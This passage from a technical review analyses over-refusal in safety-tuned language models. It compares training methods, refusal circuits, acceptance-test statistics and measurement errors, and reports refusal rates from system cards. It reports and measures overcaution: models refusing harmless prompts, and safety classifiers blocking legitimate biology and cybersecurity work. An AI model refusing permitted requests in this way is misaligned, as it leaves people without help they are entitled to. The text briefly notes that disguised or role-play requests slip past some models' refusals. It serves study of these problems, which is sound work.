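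Here $s_n^j$ is the similarity between a harmless prompt and a toxic one, $s_p^i$ is the similarity between two prompts from the same group, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Lu and colleagues set $\gamma=16$ and $m=0.25$. With these values, a harmless-toxic pair with a similarity of 0.9 has an exponent of about 12, while a pair at 0.3 has one of about 0.4, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most. The layers above the middle one stay frozen during this stage, which is followed by ordinary safety fine-tuning.

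Lu and colleagues also prove that, with the upper layers frozen, the similarity of two prompts' effects on the weights has an upper bound that falls as the prompts' activations become less similar. A falling upper bound doesn't guarantee that the similarity itself falls, so they also estimated the similarity directly and found that it dropped substantially between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes. The lookalikes came from XSTest, and the researchers had used all of its safe prompts for training.

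For comparison, they added the same XSTest prompts to ordinary safety fine-tuning, with helpful answers:

| Model and measure (%) | Ordinary | Harmless prompts added | Contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OR-Bench answered | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful blocked | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench answered | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful blocked | 95 | 95 | 94 |
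| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench answered | 59 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful blocked | 93 | 91 | 91 |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal on all three models with little or no loss in safety. OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest here because none of its prompts were in the training data.

The comparison with added prompts is less fair. The 250 harmless lookalikes made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, which contained four times as many refusals. The resulting models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts they had just been trained to answer, which suggests that the share of lookalikes was too small. Liu and colleagues used more than six harmless prompts for every ten harmful ones. Contrastive refinement used the same 250 prompts in a separate training stage, with harmless and harmful prompts balanced in each batch. The results show that a separate stage can work with few prompts,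 but they don't show that it works better than a well-balanced mixture.

Taking the two groups from different sources also carries the risk, described for probes, that the model might separate them by style. The results on new benchmarks make it unlikely that this is all it learned, but prompts matched in wording would still be a better choice.

The method makes models worse at other tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. For both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a judge model rated the ordinary model's answers to general requests better 54% of the time.

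*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) offers some support, in a much simpler setting, for the idea behind contrastive refinement. Its models learn to copy either the first or the last item of a sequence, and then to refuse one of these two tasks. Over-refusal of the other task was correlated with how far the model used separate components for the two. This fits the view that refusal spreads through shared components, although copying is very different from judging harm.

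### Training objectives and refusal circuits

The training objective also affects over-refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models with ordinary supervised training, with supervised training that added written reasoning explaining why each request is safe or harmful, and with ORPO, a preference method that trains on a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for over-refusal. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, most of them disguised.

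| Model | Training | XSTest refused | StrongREJECT answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 59.6 (54–65) | 34.3 | 47.8 |
| | With reasoning | 42.8 (37–49) | 6.7 | 45.3 |
| | ORPO | 34.4 (29–40) | 1.2 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 36.0 (30–42) | 31.0 | 44.2 |
| | With reasoning | 0.8 (0–2) | 7.9 | 38.6 |
| | ORPO | 31.6 (25–38) | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 62.4 (57–68) | 7.4 | 35.3 |
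| | With reasoning | 24.0 (18–30) | 4.3 | 36.6 |
| | ORPO | 32.0 (27–38) | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal on all three models and made them safer on StrongREJECT. This agrees with Kim and Kim's result that reasons are better training targets than stock refusals. Nguyen and colleagues count refusals by matching stock phrases, so they may have missed some that were phrased as explanations. Gemma's 0.8% in particular needs checking with a better judge.

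ORPO blocked the largest number of harmful requests on all three models. Ordinary supervised training refused at least as many harmless prompts as ORPO on every model, though Nguyen and colleagues stress ORPO's over-refusal on Gemma. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

They then looked for the components that produce refusals, using activation patching. This runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value on a harmless prompt. The effect is

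$$\Delta=\frac{F(\text{patched})-F(\text{harmful})}{F(\text{harmless})-F(\text{harmful})},$$

where $F$ is the refusal score used earlier. A value of 1 means the swap removes the refusal signal completely, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative value means the component had been holding refusal back.

On Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after supervised training ($-0.33$), and a late feed-forward layer had the largest after training with reasoning ($+0.90$). With ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers. On Gemma, supervised training and ORPO spread the effect evenly over heads and feed-forward layers, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few feed-forward layers. On Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated under all three objectives. So the objective can change which components matter, but how much depends on the model.

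Nguyen and colleagues suggest that supervised models are easier to trick with role-play and similar disguises because their refusals depend on attention heads, which react to particular words. That could be true of Llama, but it doesn't fit Gemma, where the supervised model was vulnerable in the same way but the effect was not concentrated in heads. The researchers also didn't swap cue words in the prompts, so we can't tell from the circuits which model relied least on spurious cues.

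The circuit measurements are somewhat unstable. In two runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered, even though the researchers had tried to remove all randomness. The study also used only one model size per family for each objective. In practice, an auditor's map of the components behind refusal may stop being accurate when the developer changes the training objective, and the auditor then has to make a new one.

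## Deciding whether the constraint was worth it

By this point a developer may have several versions of one model: one trained with an explanation penalty, one with sanitized prompts added, and one with the stock apology removed from its refusals. Each will probably refuse fewer harmless prompts than the model did after ordinary safety fine-tuning. An acceptance test for choosing between them has five steps:

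1. Fix the highest acceptable rate of answering harmful prompts.
2. Adjust every version to that rate and compare how many harmless prompts each one refuses.
3. Repeat the comparison on cues that were left out of training.
4. Measure general ability.
5. Count the cost in labels and computing.

The developer sets the limit on lost safety before looking at the results, because after seeing a large drop in over-refusal they would be tempted to accept whatever loss of safety came with it.

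### Setting the limit and adjusting to it

A single limit on harmful answers across all harmful prompts can hide a serious weakness in one category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, shows that the model gave harmful answers more often than the earlier Claude Opus 5, mostly because of one category, illegal substances. A developer should therefore set a stricter limit for the most dangerous categories and a separate one for disguised requests.

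Small test sets make limits hard to verify. If a model answers 10 of 200 harmful prompts, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. For the developer to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the model would have to answer no more than four of the 200 prompts.

To adjust a version to the limit, the developer can use the refusal score $F$ from the discussion of attribution. The model refuses roughly when

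$$F(x) > \tau,$$

with $\tau=0$ by default. Making refusal openings less probable before the model picks its first word has the same effect as raising $\tau$. The developer chooses $\tau$ on one set of harmful prompts and reports results on another.

This doesn't work for models that decide later in the answer, such as reasoning models, or those trained to explain their refusals without a stock opening. For these, the developer can train each version with several proportions of refusals, or test it with several system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that ask for more or less caution. Each setting gives one pair of error rates, and the developer compares the versions at settings where their error rates on harmful prompts match.

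### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The test set has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and a model may answer at most 5% of the harmful ones.

| Version | Harmless refused | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 (30.0%) | 10 (5%) |
| With penalty, as trained | 45 (18.0%) | 22 (11%) |
| With penalty, adjusted to the limit | 74 (29.6%) | 10 (5%) |
| With sanitized prompts, adjusted to the limit | 48 (19.2%) | 10 (5%) |

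Every version gets the same prompts, so the confidence interval should use the changes on individual prompts. If $a$ prompts change in one direction and $b$ in the other, out of $n$, the net change and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$.

Suppose the penalized model, as trained, answers 38 harmless prompts that the original refused and refuses 8 that the original answered. Over-refusal has fallen by 12 points, with an interval of 6.9 to 17.1. But the model also answers 15 harmful prompts that the original refused and refuses only 3 that the original answered. The rate of answering harmful prompts has risen by 6 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 10.1, and this breaks the limit.

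After adjustment to the limit, the penalized model answers 13 harmless prompts that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original answered, an improvement of only 0.4 points (interval $-3.5$ to 4.3). Nearly all of the apparent gain came from a lower threshold, which the developer could have set without any training. The model trained with sanitized prompts answers 33 harmless prompts that the original refused and refuses 6 that the original answered, an improvement of 10.8 points (6.1 to 15.5) at the same level of safety.

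These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat $\tau$ as known. A better method is to resample both kinds of prompt from the test results with replacement, set $\tau$ again on each sample, and repeat this a thousand times. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, and measuring it requires more runs.

When nobody can adjust the threshold, a measure from signal detection theory gives a rough answer:

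$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless refused}).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. If the refusal scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between the curves, which doesn't change when the threshold moves. In the example, $d'$ is 2.17 before the penalty and 2.14 after it, so the penalty has not made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

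The same calculation can be tried on the three inference-time fixes that Yuan and colleagues tested. Their unmodified models refused an average of 9.8% of safe prompts and answered 50.3% of unsafe ones. Attention steering cut refusals of safe prompts to 4.3% but raised the share of unsafe prompts answered to 61%. Lowering the threshold enough to get the same cut in refusals should have raised that share to about 67%, so most of steering's benefit looks like a threshold shift. Rephrasing cut refusals of safe prompts to 2.3%, and the models answered 53% of unsafe prompts, compared with about 76% expected from an equivalent threshold change. Rephrasing therefore seems to have helped the models tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, though this is approximate because the figures are averages over four models.

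### What minimal pairs add

A minimal pair directly tests whether a model can tell harmful questions from harmless ones. Suppose the house question has a refusal score of 5 and the balloon question a score of 4, and the model refuses both. If the threshold is raised to 4.5, the model still refuses the house question but answers the balloon question, so the pair now looks correct. But if "How can I kill a person?" has a score of 3, the model now answers that too. The gap between the house and balloon scores is still 1, so the model is no better at telling them apart.

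Counting correct pairs is therefore not enough. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, with the same error rates as before for the original model and the lower threshold:

| Result | Before | Lower threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful prompt refused | 66 | 72 | 77 |
| Both refused | 29 | 17 | 18 |
| Both answered | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Only the harmless prompt refused | 1 | 1 | 1 |
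| *Harmful prompt has the higher score* | 88 | 88 | 95 |

The lower threshold raises the number of correct pairs from 66 to 72, but it also more than doubles the number of pairs in which the model answers both prompts. Moving the threshold can't change which prompt in a pair has the higher score, so the number in the last row rises only if the model has become better at telling the two prompts apart. Without access to $F$, an auditor can sample 20 answers to each prompt and compare how often the model refuses, although pairs that the model always refuses or always answers then give no information.

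Step 3 repeats this test with cues that were left out of training. A developer who has confirmed 40 cues could use 30 in the penalty or the new training data and hold out the other 10. Related words belong on the same side of the split, since a model trained on "kill" has already learned something about "killing". If over-refusal falls for the 30 cues but not for the other 10, the method has fixed only the cues it was trained on. That may still be useful, but the developer will need to keep adding cues.

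### General ability and cost

To check general ability, the developer compares the versions on the same questions and calculates the same kind of interval. If 80 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, the interval is about 1.8 points either way, so the test would probably miss a one-point loss. The developer should also read a sample of the newly answered harmless prompts, because a model that replies to the balloon question with vague advice about being careful no longer counts as refusing but still hasn't helped the user.

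The comparison should include the preparation time each method needs before training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that marking cue words in 2,000 prompts takes a minute each, or about 33 hours, and that checking 250 sanitized prompts takes four minutes each, or about 17 hours. If the penalty also doubles the training time, it is worth using only if it outperforms the sanitized prompts at the same safety limit. The sanitized prompts are also easier to reuse for the next model.

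### How measurement goes wrong

Phrase detectors miss partial refusals. Yuan and colleagues classified answers by hand and found that DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of safe prompts and partially refused another 2.7%, averaged over 12 types of prompt. A detector that caught only full refusals would have missed about two thirds of the total. But the partial category also includes irrelevant answers and replies that the model doesn't know some private detail about a fictional character. Four of DeepSeek-R1's eight partial refusals were to questions about such details. If someone asks for Harry Potter's social security number, saying that there isn't one may be the best answer.

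Partial refusals of harmful prompts can hide a failure. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a requested injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. A phrase detector would probably record this as a refusal. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so it counted many such answers as harmful, even when they discouraged drug use.

Counting refusals is even harder when a developer wants partial answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "safe completions", an approach that favors giving whatever help is safe over following rigid rules about when to refuse. Evaluators of a model trained this way have to check whether the model withheld the right part of an answer.

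Phrase matching can also bias the comparison between methods, because it exaggerates the improvement in a model trained to refuse without stock phrases.

Adding a model judge reduces these errors, but what remains can still swamp a low refusal rate. Pu and colleagues first matched phrases and then asked GPT-4o-mini about the remaining answers. On 500 answers checked by hand, 94% of the refusals they recorded were real, and they caught 91% of all refusals. Suppose half of those 500 answers were refusals. The figures then imply that the method wrongly flags about 6% of ordinary answers. For a model that really refuses 5% of harmless prompts, it would report about

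$$0.05\times 0.91 + 0.95\times 0.058 \approx 10\%,$$

which is twice the true rate. For a model that refuses 1%, it would report nearly 7%.

Judges also disagree with each other. In Luo and colleagues' sparse-feature experiments, two judges' ratings of one damaged model differed by more than 40 points. People should therefore check a random sample of answers from every version, including answers the judge did not flag, without knowing which version produced them.

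Public benchmarks become less useful once developers train on them. Lu and colleagues used all of XSTest's safe prompts in training, so their models' XSTest scores are weak evidence of how the models handle new prompts. Pu and colleagues argue that such contamination inflates results, but they don't measure by how much. A developer can check for this inflation by writing new prompts of the same types and comparing refusal rates on the old and new sets.

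Pu and colleagues' remedy is to generate new prompts around each model's triggers. They produced 450,000 prompts for 25 models, including a hard subset of 30,000, each refused by at least five models. This makes memorization less likely, but a model whose refusals were used to select the hard subset will tend to look worse on it than an equally cautious model released later. The refusal rate on such prompts also doesn't measure how often ordinary users are refused.

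People disagree about which prompts are harmless. Yuan and colleagues label the question "Should human gene editing be allowed to enhance intelligence?" as unsafe outside an academic setting, although many people would expect a model to discuss it anywhere. If a test set has 250 prompts labeled harmless and the developer's policy is to refuse 12 of them, a model that follows the policy perfectly will have an over-refusal rate of almost 5%. The developer should have two people label the prompts before seeing the model's answers, and report results with and without the prompts they disagree on.

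Labels can also depend on context that the model never receives. Yuan and colleagues built a second benchmark of 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, and most of the prompts are safe only within their scenario. One scenario is a German lesson that starts with a request to translate "How can I buy weapons on the dark web?" DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of prompts over the first five turns but 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% over the last 15.

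Yuan and colleagues blame accumulated deviations from the expected answers. But by their description, they gave the model the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it received the new prompt and at most four of its own earlier answers. By turn 20 it had to infer the scenario from those answers, so some refusals counted as errors may have been reasonable.

### How large the problem is now

Anthropic's September 2026 figures show over-refusal rates under 2% for its recent models. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports percentages for each model on its own and on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

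| Model | Harmless refused, alone | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful response, alone | Harmful response, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 3.66 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 3.06 | 0.46 |

These numbers also show why the safety limit has to come first. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 but gave more harmful responses, so we can't tell from those two rates alone which model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures, so no adjustment is needed.

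The system prompt behaves like a change of threshold. On every model it reduced harmful responses and increased refusals of harmless requests, without changing the weights. Adding it moved $d'$ from about 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5 and from about 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5. The bell-curve assumption behind $d'$ is shaky at such extreme rates, but a developer should still try a system prompt before training a penalty. Anthropic warns that scores for the same model vary between system cards because it updates the tests, so only figures from the same card are comparable.

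Anthropic reported a similar pattern in cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The small open models in this literature refuse harmless prompts far more often. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, they refused 34% to 74% of them after ordinary safety training and 19% to 34% after the proposed remedy. Some of the gap comes from the tests, because Liu and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke false refusals, while Anthropic used appropriate requests on sensitive subjects. Yuan and colleagues tested four models released in 2024 and early 2025, which refused 3.9% to 27.4% of prompts designed to sound unsafe. A fair comparison would give the newest commercial models and the small open ones the same prompts.

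Size alone doesn't explain the difference either. Pu and colleagues found that false refusals fell as Llama models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters but rose with size in the Gemma and Qwen families.

The benchmarks used to develop these methods are too small to measure refusal rates as low as Anthropic's. A model that refuses 0.34% of harmless prompts has a 43% chance of refusing none in a set of 250. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.34% to 0.17%, a developer would need about 14,000 prompts for each version. A method that reduces over-refusal by 20 percentage points in a small model may have no measurable effect on a leading one, because so little over-refusal is left to remove.

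Users of the leading models can still get many refusals, because separate classifiers may block requests that the model itself would answer. Anthropic's rates above exclude these production safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions. The rate depends heavily on the subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

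Some of those blocks were intended, so not all of them were over-refusals, but Anthropic evidently thought there were too many. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while continuing to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless uses as a precaution. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* is the same model as the more restricted Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards.

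Retraining a chat model can't fix false refusals caused by a separate classifier. An acceptance test should therefore cover the whole product as well as the model, and record which part blocked each request. If the classifier causes most of the false refusals, its training data is the place to look for spurious cues.

### Interpretability in laboratory practice

Anthropic uses tools related to the ones described here. It lists real-time probes, probably of the kind described earlier, among its production safeguards. Its system card for Fable 5.1 also includes white-box analyses, which examine a model's internals, to help check how reliable the alignment assessment is.

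Neither statement shows that Anthropic uses interpretability to train refusals or to find the words that cause false refusals. A probe that blocks dangerous requests can also depend on wording, so using one in production does not show that the refusals are well founded. To show that, a laboratory would have to publish results on minimal pairs and held-out cues at a stated safety limit.

### Choosing a method

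A data fix here means adding harmless prompts with similar wording to the training set, or rewriting the stock refusals.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects or changes | Best control | When a data fix should come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cues and editing prompts | Training data for counts, model access for edits | Suspected words, phrasings and formats | The same edits on the model before safety fine-tuning | As soon as an edit confirms a cue, since the edited prompts can serve as training data |
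| Token attribution | Gradients, or many runs per prompt | Words that nobody had listed | Deleting equal numbers of random words | When counting has already found the cue |
| Explanation penalty | Confirmed cue words and control of training | Reduces reliance on the marked words | A penalty of equal strength on random words | When harmless prompts containing the cue are easy to write |
| Probes | Activations and minimal pairs | Whether the model represents a refused prompt as harmful | A word-count classifier on the same pairs | When the model represents harmless prompts as harmful and needs more examples |
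| Sparse features | A dictionary that works on the chat model | Topics or phrasings shared by many prompts | Random features active on the same prompts | When replacing a word in the prompt already identifies the cue |
| Attribution-guided data | Token scores and a model to write new prompts | Adds harmless prompts that contain likely cues | Prompts written around random words | When the developer hasn't yet tried plain sanitized prompts |
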